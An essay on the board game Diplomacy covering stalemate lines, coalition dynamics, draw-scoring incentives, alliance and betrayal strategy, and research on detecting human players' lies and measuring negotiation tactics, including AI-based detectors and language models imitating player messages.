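The weaker powers can count on a draw only if they can hold the leader back. On most of the board, they would have to guess each turn where the leader will attack, and they would eventually guess wrong. But in some positions a few units can stop every possible attack, and players who can no longer win spend much of the late game trying to reach one.

### The line across the middle of the board

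Stalemate lines exist because a tie favours the unit already in a province, and because only units that can reach a province can attack it or support an attack on it. If three enemy units can reach a province, their strongest possible attack has a strength of 3. A defending unit with two supporters matches that strength, so it is safe as long as no enemy can attack the supporters. Agar, in *The Curse of Stalemate Lines*, compares the result to a chain-link fence, since each unit keeps the enemy out of a province from which it could attack the next. The line must end at the edge of the board or at Switzerland, which no unit may enter, so that the enemy can't get round it.

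According to Walker's *The Gamer's Guide To Diplomacy* (1979), the first known stalemate positions appeared in the magazine *Wild 'n Woolly* in 1966, seven years after Calhamer started selling the game. Players have since catalogued dozens. Most protect fewer than 17 of the 34 centres, which is too few to stop a single leader, because a coalition that holds only 16 leaves the leader the other 18, enough to win.

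The Diplomatic Pouch, an online magazine for players, traces the main stalemate line from the border between St Petersburg and Moscow, through the provinces without supply centres between Germany and Austria, then through Piedmont and the western Mediterranean to North Africa. Each side has 17 centres, so a power that conquers one whole side is still one short of the 18 it needs to win. The north-western side has the home centres of England, France and Germany, plus Scandinavia, the Low Countries, Spain, Portugal and St Petersburg. The south-eastern side has Austria, Italy, Turkey, the Balkans, Tunis and the rest of Russia.

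The stalemate line shows up in the results of real games. In *The Statistician*, Burton mapped the centres that winners held in several thousand solos. French winners held St Petersburg almost twice as often as Venice, although Venice is two moves from Marseilles and St Petersburg is at least four from any French home centre. In *The Great Stalemate Line*, Asal searched a database in 2002 and found that in 34% of 1,840 solos the winner held all 17 centres on one side of the line, plus others across it. Of 158 two-way draws, 31% ended with one power holding exactly the north-west and the other exactly the south-east.

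The stalemate line hinders some powers much less than others. Russia starts with centres on both sides, and Burton found that only 5% of Russian solo wins did not include St Petersburg. England and Turkey must move four spaces to reach the nearest centre on the far side.

### Thirteen units for seventeen centres

Agar gives an example of a line that holds the north-west against a power that has overrun the south-east. Six units stand in the provinces that the enemy can attack, and seven more support them from behind.

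| Province held | Where attacks can come from | Strongest attack | Supporters | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | Moscow, Livonia | 2 | Norway | 2 |
| Berlin | Prussia, Silesia | 2 | Baltic Sea | 2 |
| Munich | Silesia, Bohemia, Tyrolia | 3 | Kiel, Ruhr | 3 |
| Marseilles | Piedmont, Gulf of Lyon | 2 | Gascony | 2 |
| Spain | Gulf of Lyon, Western Mediterranean | 2 | Portugal | 2 |
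| Mid-Atlantic Ocean | Western Mediterranean, North Africa | 2 | North Atlantic | 2 |

Munich needs the most help. It has seven neighbours, but Berlin, Kiel, Ruhr and Burgundy are behind the line, so enemy armies can come only from Silesia, Bohemia and Tyrolia. One army can attack with support from the other two, for a strength of 3. The army in Munich, with support from Kiel and Ruhr, also has a strength of 3, so the attack fails. The attackers can't cut those supports because they can't reach Kiel or Ruhr without first taking Munich or Berlin.

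The other rows work the same way, so the defenders can give identical orders every turn. The leader gains nothing from knowing those orders in advance. A bigger army doesn't help either, because only ten provinces and sea areas on the leader's side touch the line, and each has room for one unit. A leader with 17 units would have seven with nothing to attack. The defenders can also have 17 units, four more than they need to hold the line.

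The line holds only if the enemy has no fleets in the northern seas or beyond Gibraltar. If the leader had a fleet in the Gulf of Bothnia, it could attack the Baltic Sea and cut the support for Berlin. An army from Prussia with support from Silesia would then take Berlin by 2 to 1. Players call a unit behind the line a raider. Berch writes in *Stalemate Lines* that a raider can also capture an unguarded centre, so that the defenders have to remove a unit they need. He advises defenders to count their spare units first, since two extra are often enough to follow and contain a raider.

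Even a stalemate line that protects only a few centres matters when two or more powers are winning together. Three fleets in and around the Mid-Atlantic can keep southern fleets out of the Atlantic and protect England's home centres and Portugal, as long as no other enemy fleet is in the north. Walker imagines two southern allies who hold the other 30 centres, 15 each, and cannot capture the last four. Neither can reach 18 without stabbing the other, and England can point this out to both. Two allies who sincerely meant to finish at 17 centres each are in the same position once a third player has a line they can't break.

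### Enemies on the same front

A single power that owned all 17 north-western centres could set up Agar's line without much trouble. More often, the centres are divided among England, France and Germany, which were fighting one another until a turn or two earlier.

When rivals combine against a leader, their units are in the wrong places for a common defence. A French army in Belgium that was threatening Germany needs two turns to reach Gascony, and it protects nothing on the way. The coalition may also have too many armies and too few fleets. Berch points out that players can correct this imbalance when they lose centres, because they choose which units to remove.

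Ownership is another problem, because eight of the thirteen units in the line stand on supply centres. If an English army is holding Munich on Germany's behalf when a Fall turn ends, England takes Munich and Germany has to remove a unit. So each power has to garrison its own centres with whatever units it has nearby. Berch mentions players who spot the line and arrange their pieces, then discover that one ally's army is on another's centre.

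No unit in the line guards the other nine centres behind it, which include London, Paris, Brest, Belgium and Holland. The army in Gascony is next to Paris and Brest, and the army in Ruhr is next to Belgium and Holland. Calhamer wrote that rivals who form a line must expose their territories to each other, and here that means leaving these centres open to players who were trying to capture them last year. If a French army in Ruhr takes Holland instead of supporting Munich, Munich's defence drops to 2 against an attack of 3, and the German player could lose two centres in one turn.

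Economists would call a successful block a public good. Every survivor shares in the draw, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each would like the others to provide the units. Agar's line has four units to spare, so one power can keep back two, to guard its borders or capture a stray centre, and the line will still hold. But if England, France and Germany each keep back two, only eleven units are left for a line that needs thirteen.

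When the coalition has exactly as many units as it needs, no player can leave the work to the others, because any missing unit opens a gap. The main obstacle is then fear, since a player who sends everything to the front will suffer badly if a partner doesn't. Calhamer had seen some allies take "pot-shots at one another" while trying not to bring the alliance down, and others defend timidly because they suspected each other.

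A small power can matter as much as a large one in stopping a leader. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Scoring Draws* describes a game in which Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia and Turkey together held a line against France. Italy finished with six centres and Russia with two. The writer, who had been part of the coalition, argued that Italy had not done three times better, since any one of the five could have let France win. Sum-of-squares scoring would have given Italy nine times as many points as Russia.

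### What a smaller share of partners is worth

A coalition that has stopped the leader often delays agreeing to a draw because some members want to eliminate a partner first. Players call this whittling the draw.

Suppose A, B and C have 16, 10 and 8 centres, and B and C are holding A back. Under draw-size scoring, a three-way draw gives B one third. If B can eliminate C and still hold A, B gets half. But attacking C takes units away from the defence, so there is some probability $r$ that A wins outright and B gets nothing. Whittling pays only if

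$$(1-r)\cdot\tfrac12>\tfrac13,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r<\tfrac13$$

B should therefore refuse if the risk of A winning solo is more than one in three. With $n$ survivors, the same calculation gives a limit of $1/n$, so players in a five-way draw should accept at most a 20% risk to eliminate one of them.

In *How often do games draw?*, a webDiplomacy forum thread from December 2020, a player called RoganJosh applied the rule to a leader who must guess between two equally likely options. In a four-way draw, the others should accept at most a 25% risk of the leader winning when they try to eliminate a partner from the draw, which is known as whittling. If the leader needs one correct guess, the risk is 50%, and the others should leave their partner alone. If the leader needs two, the risk is 25%, and whittling breaks even. If the leader needs three, the risk is 12.5%, and whittling is worthwhile.

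Under sum-of-squares scoring, B doesn't have to eliminate anybody. The last column gives the largest risk of A winning solo that B could accept to move from the first position to the one shown.

| Centres of A, B, C | A's share | B's share | C's share | Risk B could accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 10, 8 | 61.0% | 23.8% | 15.2% | |
| 16, 11, 7 | 60.1% | 28.4% | 11.5% | 16% |
| 17, 13, 4 | 61.0% | 35.7% | 3.4% | 33% |

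In the last row, B takes three centres from C and A takes one. B's share rises from about 0.24 to 0.36 while A's hardly changes, so nearly all of B's gain comes from C. B could justify the same one-in-three risk for these three centres as for eliminating C under draw-size scoring. Under sum-of-squares scoring even a single centre is worth some risk, whereas under draw-size scoring B gains nothing from taking seven of C's eight centres unless B also gets the eighth. Sum-of-squares scoring therefore gives partners a reason to take centres from each other while the leader is still dangerous, and in this example doing so leaves A one centre from victory.

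Researchers have to pick one of these rules when they train and test programs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used sum-of-squares scoring except in anonymous games against people, where the human host chose the scoring rule.

So far the calculation treats the risk as fixed, but C has some control over it. If B is about to eliminate C, C will score nothing whether the game ends in a two-way draw or a solo for A, so C loses nothing by helping A. A needs only two more centres, and C has eight to give away. The risk may therefore be highest when B attacks C, and C's best protection is for B to realize this in time.

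The leader can make it safer for one rival to attack another. Under draw-size scoring, the leader also does better from a two-way draw than from a three-way one, so if it doubts that it can win alone, it may agree to pull back while one rival eliminates the other. One player in a webDiplomacy thread complained about a game in which Turkey, the leader, had withdrawn its units so far that the others had nothing to fear from eliminating a partner. RoganJosh disagreed about that position, but thought that players who can negotiate can usually set terms for the leader before they eliminate a partner. Players can't do this in no-press games, where messages aren't allowed, and he advised never trying to eliminate a partner in those games.

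### How blocks fail

Calhamer thought that players nearly always form the grand alliance against a leader too late. One reason is that a growing power is often another player's useful ally. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a 2020 teaching game in which Austria persuaded Turkey to help destroy Russia, and Germany became convinced that allying with Austria was its only chance of survival. Several pairings of Germany, Italy and Turkey could have reduced Austria's power, but none of them formed.

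Leaders can encourage their rivals to delay combining against them. The Diplomatic Pouch advises ambitious players to avoid looking like a threat, preferably by letting another player look like one. If a coalition forms anyway, it suggests winning over a small country near elimination with an offer of survival or revenge, because one holdout can often break a coalition.

Grudges also keep rivals from combining against a leader, even when the leader does nothing to divide them. In *A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw*, written around 1978, Hucknall complained that players refuse to forgive stabs from earlier in the game, or even from other games, and so won't cooperate when it matters most. A reputation for revenge can discourage a stab, but a player who insists on taking revenge may let a third player win.

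A small power that can't win may still be able to decide who does, which players call kingmaking. Birsan's *Whittling the Draw Size and the Win Only School* explains how a leader can use this. The ideal position is a 15-10-3-3-2-1 split, in which the leader has 15 centres and the power with 10 leads the opposition. The leader first encourages that power to aim for a draw shared by fewer players. Then he tells the four small powers, truthfully, that their big partner means to eliminate them. He offers them a chance to beat the person who betrayed them, and avoids the word "win". If the first small power he approaches gives up instead of changing sides, he goes to the next and points to what just happened.

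Birsan's method works on players who would rather lose to a leader than be excluded from a draw by their allies. A coalition can defend against it by agreeing early that no member will be excluded, but the others have to believe the larger partner, which would gain by breaking its word under either scoring rule.

Some players will settle for second place. In Calhamer's postal game at 17, 11 and 6 centres, the player on 11 could have secured second place by giving the leader one centre, for a final score of 18-10-6. The block against the leader held partly because that player cared only about wins and draws. The player on 6 was interested in second place but couldn't get it, because any attack on the power with 11 would have let the leader win at once.

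Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* argues that any credit for second place breaks the game, because the leader can promise second place to the most dangerous rival. The leader will keep the promise because they lose nothing by doing so, and this makes it one of the few offers in Diplomacy that a rival can safely believe.

A power that survives on the far side of the board may also help a leader without meaning to. Burton found that Germany won 8.0% of all games but 12.6% of those in which Turkey survived. He thinks a surviving Turkey occupies the powers that would otherwise stop Germany. That is plausible, but he counted survivors at the end of the game, and a quick German solo would leave distant powers alive more often, whether or not they had helped.

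### Whether a draw is a proper goal

A player who prefers a draw to a loss has a reason to keep defending the stalemate line even with no hope of winning. Players have argued since at least the 1960s about whether they should.

Calhamer defended the draw as the only result besides a win that the rulebook recognizes. He thought most positions players actually reach would probably be drawn with best play. He also denied that a draw is inconclusive, since three players who draw have finished above the other four. Hucknall went further and argued that a game between seven reliable players, each aiming for the best result still open to them, should always end in a three- or four-way draw. He reviewed his own finished games, and in every one he had won, he found a late moment when the others might have stopped him. Such moments are easy to find afterwards, and he reviewed only his own games, but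 the argument is reasonable. The other players can usually see a solo coming, and if they all prefer a draw, they have the motive and the units to prevent it.

David Maletsky argued in Diplomacy World (2020) that a solo win is, as a matter of fact, the object of the game, and that scoring systems exist only because most players in a tournament would otherwise be tied. A contributor to the webDiplomacy thread *Drawing is the new winning?* recalled that a draw used to mean "not losing" and complained that people now play for one from the start. Another replied that draw-size scoring is to blame because it rewards players for getting the best possible draw.

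*Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (nopunin10did, 2019) tested a claim sometimes made by defenders of whittling, that eliminating powers brings a solo closer. In 179 full-press games from PlayDip, a website that uses draw-size scoring, the number of eliminated powers had no clear relation to whether the game ended in a solo. The leader's share under the sum-of-squares formula had a strong relation, but this is nearly true by definition, because a solo winner always has at least 18 centres.

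Calhamer used "win only" to describe players who want to win but will take a draw if they can't. Birsan, who championed the idea in New York in the 1960s, meant that every result short of a win was the same to him. When he had no chance left, he sometimes made the draw as large as possible to annoy the whittlers, who wanted fewer players to share it, or tried for fun to get a unit to Edinburgh. A player like Birsan will help to stop a leader only while still hoping to win, so a coalition can rely much more on Calhamer's kind of win-only player.

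Maletsky and Calhamer do not really disagree, because the rulebook can make the solo the object of the game and still leave a draw as the next best result. Players still have to decide how much safety to give up for a chance of winning, and Walker may be right that there is no single answer. How they decide affects how well blocks work, because a player who knows that the others value draws can expect their help against a leader. That player can also expect them to pass up chances to win.

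### How often anybody wins

Solos are not rare, at least across all players, whereas they would be rare if good players could always stop a leader. Self's *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy* (1995) and Nelson's *The Endgame in Diplomacy* give early figures, both counted from games played by e-mail. Later counts are larger. One of them, from the 2021 webDiplomacy thread *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?*, covers ranked games on the standard map.

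| Source | Games | Press | Scoring rule | Solos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 635 | not separated | not given | about 50% |
| Nelson | 260 | not given | not given | 40% |
| Burton | 5,492 | full-press | not given | 46.7% |
| Burton | 4,878 | no-press | not given | 58.8% |
| *No Press Diplomacy* | 156,468 | mixed, mostly with messages | not separated | 39.9% |
| *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?* | 37,831 | not given | mixed | 59% |
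| *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?* | 295, high stakes | not given | draw-size | 24% |
| *How often do games draw?* | 27,084 | with messages | per centre | 63.5% |
| *How often do games draw?* | 12,725 | with messages | draw-size | 42.2% |
| *How often do games draw?* | 281, high stakes | with messages | draw-size | 20.3% |

The remaining games were draws. In the high-stakes games, each player bet more than 100 points, which webDiplomacy players treat as a rough sign of experience. Some of these collections probably overlap. About a tenth of the games in *No Press Diplomacy* used other maps.

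Per-centre scoring, which webDiplomacy has since dropped, gave players points for the centres they held even if somebody else won, so a power in second place could score well without winning. The solo rate under that rule was 21 percentage points higher than under draw-size scoring, as Calhamer and Arkenstone Publishing would predict. But when the player who collected these figures split the per-centre games into an earlier and a later half, the rate fell from about 70% to about 50%, so something other than the scoring rule changed the results by nearly as much as the difference between the two rules.

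Experience seems to make solos much less likely. In games with messages and draw-size scoring, the solo rate at high stakes was half the overall rate. Experienced players know the stalemate lines and see a solo coming earlier. They also drop out less often, and when a player stops sending orders, the nearest neighbour can take their centres. Many solos in the larger collections may be due more to a player dropping out than to a coalition failing to form.

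It is unclear how much talking helps players stop a leader. In Burton's collection, solos were 12 percentage points more common without messages, which fits the idea that players need to talk to build a line. On webDiplomacy, the difference under draw-size scoring was only about two points (44% without messages, 42% with them), though at high stakes it was again about 12. In no-press games, sum-of-squares scoring produced more solos than draw-size scoring, 50% against 44%. One player in the thread suggested that powers with one to three centres throw the game under sum-of-squares scoring because they have so little to gain from a draw.

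The players in all these games chose their own scoring rule, stakes and opponents, so the differences can't be attributed to any one cause. Someone who picks draw-size scoring may already like draws. To isolate the effect of the rule, a website would have to assign it at random to players of similar strength.

Even a reliable count of draws would not show how many resulted from a blocking coalition. *No Press Diplomacy* reports that England, France and Turkey each shared in a draw in 43% or 44% of games, and the other four powers in 33% to 37%. Berch would expect a gap like this, because nearly every stalemate line needs English or Turkish home centres. Self found a similar pattern but explained it more simply, saying that powers in the corners of the map are harder to eliminate. Nelson estimated that about 75% of games that come down to three powers end in a draw, but he worked backwards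 from final positions and didn't know whether anyone had been close to winning.

Some games end in a draw without anyone blocking the leader. Burton expected drawn games to last longer than solos, since leaders tend to keep attacking a stalemate line after they have lost any hope of breaking it, but they lasted about as long. He concluded that players agree to some draws well before they have to. Asal had done this himself, and said it would be more honest to call it abandoning the game. The final centre counts don't distinguish these games from ones in which former enemies built a line just in time. The players' messages might, but the dataset used in *No Press Diplomacy* doesn't include them.

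## How human players make, keep and break alliances

Most alliances begin long before anyone is close to winning, often as an agreement between neighbours to leave a shared border alone.

### What neighbours can offer each other

Suppose England and France have five units each. If each keeps two back to watch the other, they have six between them to use against Germany. If they trust each other completely, they can leave that front wide open and attack with all ten. The British player Richard Sharp thought this kind of trust gave two countries a "colossal advantage". He made the point in *The Game of Diplomacy* (1978), a strategy book that draws heavily on his own games by post.

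Two allies also need a target, preferably one within reach of both and with enough centres for them to grow at about the same rate. If one ally grows faster, the other has to worry about what will happen when the target is gone. Yet each wants to be the safer of the two, and Sharp advised players to make sure they could stab their partner more easily than the partner could stab them.

Sharp thought England could manage this with Germany. In the usual arrangement, England builds fleets and Germany builds armies. Germany does the heavy fighting in the middle of the board with its back to England, while English fleets spread around the western edge, within reach of the German coast. Germany can't strike first without building fleets and moving them into place, which England would notice. Sharp won a postal game this way against an old friend who was his German ally, and found the final stab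 "almost embarrassingly easy".

### The usual pairings

An alliance between England and France is harder to keep. Sharp listed the 18 centres that England could most plausibly collect, and five of them were France's three home centres, Spain and Portugal. If he was right, England can't win without turning on France. He also thought that an England busy in Scandinavia leaves its west coast open to French fleets. *The Entente Cordiale* argues instead that France is the one in danger, because in a long alliance English fleets heading for Italy spend several seasons sailing past thinly defended French centres while the French armies are away in Germany. Both can be right, since the danger depends on whose fleets are in the Atlantic.

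Sharp's remedy was for France to let England occupy Brest, the home centre where a new French fleet would threaten England most directly. In return, France would get more than its usual share of German centres. One French player accepted, and the plan worked for a couple of seasons. Then Sharp double-crossed France several times, and France retook Brest by force.

Russia and Turkey make a more feared pair, which players call the Juggernaut. Turkey is in a corner with only two neighbours, so peace with Russia lets it send all its units west, and Russia no longer has to defend the south. The main threat to trust is Russia's southern fleet, which starts next to the Black Sea. According to Diplomacy World, players usually send that fleet to the Mediterranean. Like the bargain over Brest, this makes a betrayal slower.

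The two allies in the Juggernaut, Russia and Turkey, often grow unevenly. Sharp expected the alliance to end in a runaway win for Russia, with Turkey second at best. In his figures for the first 303 British postal games, Russia won 50 and Turkey 28, but these include games in which the two were not allies. The alliance also alarms the other powers. *Refining the Juggernaut (Part I)* points out that they often try to drop their quarrels and unite against it, and that they can contain Turkey very effectively. Sharp therefore advised the two allies to hide their friendship by staging a fight over the Black Sea.

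Sharp may be biased about this pair. *Is Diplomacy in the UK Unbalanced?* accuses his book of favouring Germany and opposing any alliance between Russia and Turkey. He later changed some of his views and asked opponents not to use the book as an excuse for refusing to ally with him.

Austria and Italy have the most awkward border on the map, because Trieste and Venice are the only adjacent home centres that belong to different powers. A war between the two tends to help other powers. *Playing Italy, Part II* explains that Austria is likely to avoid fighting on two sides by helping Turkish fleets into the Ionian Sea, from which they can attack Italy. If Italy and Russia divide Austria, Russia would probably get the better share, according to *The Triple Alliance*. Sacks, in *Italy & Austria*, warned that Italy is badly placed to stop fleets coming through Gibraltar while it is taking Austrian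 centres.

Austria and Italy both have good reasons for peace, but Austria takes the bigger risk. Once Trieste falls, Vienna and Budapest are vulnerable, whereas Italy is harder to overrun even after it loses Venice, as *Of Don Juan* points out. Calhamer reported in *On Strengthening the Hand of Austria-Hungary* that players had often agreed to empty both Trieste and Venice on the first turn, and that these pacts had "invariably failed" because Italy broke them. In one game, Austria left Trieste empty without any agreement. Italy assumed that Austria would defend it and didn't attack, and Austria covered Trieste again in the Fall and built two units. If Austria had promised to leave Trieste empty, Italy would have known exactly when to attack.

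### When a stab pays

A stab wins centres at once, but it also turns a friendly neighbour into an enemy. A rough calculation shows how many centres it has to win. Suppose the traitor has $N$ units, the victim has $V$, and the stab takes $g$ centres. Once both have adjusted their forces, the traitor has $N+g$ units and the victim has $V-g$. If the traitor now needs one unit to watch each of the victim's, the number left for other fronts is

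$$(N+g)-(V-g)=N-V+2g$$

Before the stab, all $N$ were free. The traitor therefore has more free units afterwards only if $g>V/2$, that is, if the stab takes more than half of the victim's centres. With 8 units against 6, the figures are:

| Centres taken | Traitor's units | Victim's units | Traitor's units free for other fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (alliance holds) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
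| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The traitor may need fewer guards if the victim's units are far away or a third power is attacking them. But the calculation also leaves out the support that the ally used to give. A stab that takes a single centre looks like a gain on the scoresheet and can still leave the traitor weaker everywhere else. (A stab that brings the traitor to 18 centres is different, because the game ends before anyone can respond.)

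The victim usually stays an enemy. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) followed pairs of players through 249 online games. They counted supporting the other player's units as friendly, and invading the other's territory or supporting the other's enemy as hostile. Friendships were about five times as likely to turn hostile as conflicts were to turn friendly. The chance that a conflict would end in friendship was 7% after two seasons and 5% after more than ten.

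Long friendships were less likely to end than new ones. A friendship had a 35% chance of ending if the two players had helped each other for two seasons, and a 23% chance if they had done so for ten or more. This doesn't prove that allies learn to trust each other, because pairs with little reason to cooperate would already have split up.

Sharp thought victims were too quick to rule out working with their attackers again. In one postal game he stabbed an ally who had served him faithfully for five game years. The ally wrote back that it had hurt, supposed that he would now be the junior partner, and discussed next season's moves. Sharp felt guilty and relented, partly because he preferred dealing with this player to dealing with anyone else nearby. He was much less patient with players who keep fighting a former attacker even when a third power is destroying them.

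A player who deserts an ally can lose by it before gaining anything. In another game, Sharp, playing Germany, was attacking France in alliance with Italy. The French player, David Johnson, who had the strongest motive to mislead him, suggested that Germany attack Russia instead. Sharp agreed because he thought Italy was gaining more from the war than he was. Johnson then told Italy that Germany was pulling out, and Italy withdrew too. He also seems to have warned Russia, which easily stopped the German attack. French armies then invaded Germany from behind, and Sharp never recovered.

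### Telling the truth until it matters

Sharp told players to lie as much as they liked about the reasons for their moves but not about the moves themselves. This advice is much milder than the opening of his book, which describes loyalty and honesty as the marks of a born loser. A player who always moves as promised may look weak, and the others grow careless. Until it was time to strike, Sharp preferred ambiguous moves, which can hide a player's intentions without a lie.

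Sharp gives an example of how honest a player can be. In the first Fall, Germany can usually keep Russia out of Sweden. A novice just does so, but a good player tells Russia that it may have Sweden if it is struggling in the south, and that Germany will have to block it if it is doing well there. Russia may not like this, but the talks stay open and Russia has a reason to believe what Germany says next.

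Steve Doubleday was perhaps the most successful face-to-face player Sharp had met. He was genial and generous with advice, but he stabbed people at the one moment when they couldn't defend themselves or retaliate. Several victims, including Sharp, trusted him again in later games.

In face-to-face games, allies who don't trust each other often write their orders side by side, and each watches to make sure the other hands in what they agreed. Sharp knew of players who wrote the agreed orders, then ran to the lavatory and wrote new ones. One ally tricked Sharp by writing the agreed orders in front of him when a new partner had already handed in a sheet marked "second set", which replaced them.

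### Signs in what allies write

Niculae and colleagues studied whether messages reveal that a player is about to betray an ally. In one exchange from their data, Germany offers to support Austria's armies and proposes a plan for dividing the board. Austria answers, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through", thanks Germany warmly, and immediately invades Germany.

They chose pairs who had supported each other repeatedly over at least three seasons. They matched each friendship that ended in betrayal with a lasting one of similar length from a similar stage of the game. They then compared only the messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still cooperating.

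Future traitors wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and they used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims. They were also slightly more polite than their victims, but this difference may be due to chance ($p=0.09$). A program trained on such features correctly classified 57% of seasons as coming from a lasting friendship or one that would end in betrayal, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common answer.

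The researchers then tried to predict when a betrayal would happen. Shortly beforehand, the traitor became less polite, while the victim became more polite and made more requests. The researchers used a program to identify the season just before the last friendly act. Such seasons made up 14% of the sample. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of cases caught, was 0.31 out of 1. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25.

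These signals are real but too weak for a player to rely on when managing an alliance. The researchers also say that their program outperformed the human players, but the comparison is unfair because they selected victims who had kept cooperating, so every victim had missed the signs by definition. A player who noticed the signs and attacked first would appear in the data as the traitor.

The messages may also reflect the position on the board more than any player's secret intentions. Two allies with no shared targets left have less to plan together and are more likely to fight, even if neither has decided to attack yet. The program had no information about where the players' units were, so its results can't distinguish signs of a planned betrayal from the effects of the position.

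### How often players lie

Lying and betrayal can each happen without the other. To study lying directly, Peskov and colleagues (2020) had the players in twelve games label each message as truthful or a lie when they sent it. Recipients recorded whether they believed it. The senders' labels capture what they meant at the time, which later orders can't show because a player may make an honest promise and then change their mind.

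Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, counted 842 lies among the 17,289 messages, about 5%. They classed 286 of the lies, fewer than 1.7% of all messages, as deceptive moves. In one, Russia falsely tells Turkey where it will send its armies and asks for support, and Turkey agrees. The categories are crude. The researchers assigned them by searching for words such as "support", "move" and "attack", and more than half of the lies ended up under "other".

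The low rate fits Sharp's advice to lie sparingly about moves. But players reported their own lies, and a carefully worded truth that misleads an ally would probably not count as one. Even this low rate comes to about 70 lies per game, or ten per player, with about 24 per game in the category for moves.

Believing a single false promise at the wrong time can do a player serious damage. Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example in which France believes Italy's false promise to move an army from Tyrolia to Munich, and loses Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. If France had recognized the lie, it could have held Burgundy and kept an army that it later had to disband. The lie shifts the balance between France and Germany by two units.

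Distrusting everybody would be no solution, because about nineteen messages in twenty are honest and many of them offer useful help. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore built a detector for offers that sound too good to be true. It relies on Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta, to estimate how well each player will do after a given set of orders. Write $u_v$ and $u_d$ for these estimates for the possible victim and the possible deceiver. A hat marks the orders in the proposal, and plain letters are the orders each might give otherwise. The detector calculates three quantities:

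$$\text{bait}=u_v(\hat a_v,\hat a_d)-u_v(a_v,\hat a_d)$$

$$\text{switch}=u_v(\hat a_v,\hat a_d)-u_v(\hat a_v,a_d)$$

$$\text{edge}=u_d(\hat a_v,a_d)-u_d(a_v,a_d)$$

The bait is what the victim gains by going along with the plan if the other player is honest, and the switch is what the victim loses if the other player isn't. The edge is what the deceiver gains when the victim goes along. A classifier combines these three numbers with the wording of the message.

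In a test on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, the detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, mostly because they contained no proposal that the software could turn into orders. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, caught more than half of the lies but also flagged 412 honest messages. On a larger collection that included games with Cicero, human reviewers confirmed 73% of the detector's warnings. That figure may be more reliable than the 95% precision in the first test, which is based on only 20 warnings.

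The detector's one false alarm in the first test was a promise from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking it, but kept its word. Even a perfect estimate of what a player would gain by lying does not show whether the player will lie.

### Whether talk wins centres

Lies are only a small part of what players write. Li and colleagues studied negotiation more broadly in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, using 4,000 games from webDiplomacy. They used a language model to label every message for eight tactics, then compared each player's use of those tactics with how many centres that player gained or lost over the game year.

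| Tactic | Correlation with centres gained |
|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 |
| Apologizing | 0.18 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 |

All eight correlations are positive but modest. Even discussing moves accounts for less than 6% of the variation in centres gained (the square of the correlation). Programs that predicted success from the tactics and message length were right about 61% of the time, against a baseline of 50%.

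The labels contain errors. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages by hand, and their agreement with one another was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's labels matched theirs only moderately well, though better than those of paid crowd workers in an earlier study had. Random errors usually make correlations look weaker than they are, so labelling errors alone probably don't explain the positive results.

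How much people write is a bigger problem. Players who write more use more of every tactic, and stronger players may write more because they take more care over the game. The site's administrator had picked games with several experienced, successful players, but the players still differed in skill. When the researchers accounted for message length, discussing moves and building rapport still had positive coefficients, while those for reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts turned negative. These coefficients are hard to interpret on their own because the model also let each tactic's effect vary with message length.

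Li and colleagues also compared winners with randomly chosen losers who had the same number of centres. Winners used more of the tactics, most clearly when both had five or six centres. This makes it less likely that winners talked more only because they were already ahead. But two players with six centres can be in very different positions, and one with a good attack available has more to arrange with neighbours, so the opportunity could explain both the messages and the captures.

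The correlation for apologies may partly come from players who took an ally's centre and then apologized for it, since the study defines apologies as regret about past moves. To find out whether talk itself wins centres, researchers would have to randomly vary how much players can write or what kind of help they get with their messages.

In the same study, three language models wrote the next reply in 1,000 human negotiations. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A smaller Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, and often affirmed the alliance warmly without proposing any orders. All three offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts less often than human players did, and they rarely hedged or joked as people do.

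Further training on 18,420 human messages, taken from turns when players gained centres, brought all three models closer to human style. None of them played a game, so the study doesn't show whether a more human style would have helped them gain centres. They were also small models, much weaker than the strongest of their time.

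## Programs that cooperate without talking

In a no-press game, a human or program that wants an ally has to give orders that a neighbour can interpret. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built programs that were competitive with strong human players at this version of the game. But self-play without human examples, which had worked well in chess and Go, produced a program that cooperated well only with copies of itself.

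### Orders as messages

An order can carry a message even if it changes nothing on the board. The simplest friendly message is an unrequested support, such as an Italian army in Tyrolia supporting an Austrian army in Vienna that nobody is threatening.

*No Press Diplomacy* lists some stranger signals. Players propose a draw by ordering an impossible convoy to Switzerland. If a game allows impossible orders, Russia can order its army in St Petersburg to support a French move from Paris to London. The army is too far away to give that support, but France may read the order as a suggestion to attack England.

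A signal is more convincing if breaking faith afterwards would hurt the sender. Italy loses almost nothing by supporting Vienna with an idle army, and can still invade Austria on the next turn. Leaving a border undefended is better evidence of goodwill, because the neighbour could invade. A player's builds can be even stronger evidence, because units can't switch between army and fleet. If Germany builds only fleets, France can see that Germany won't march on Paris soon.

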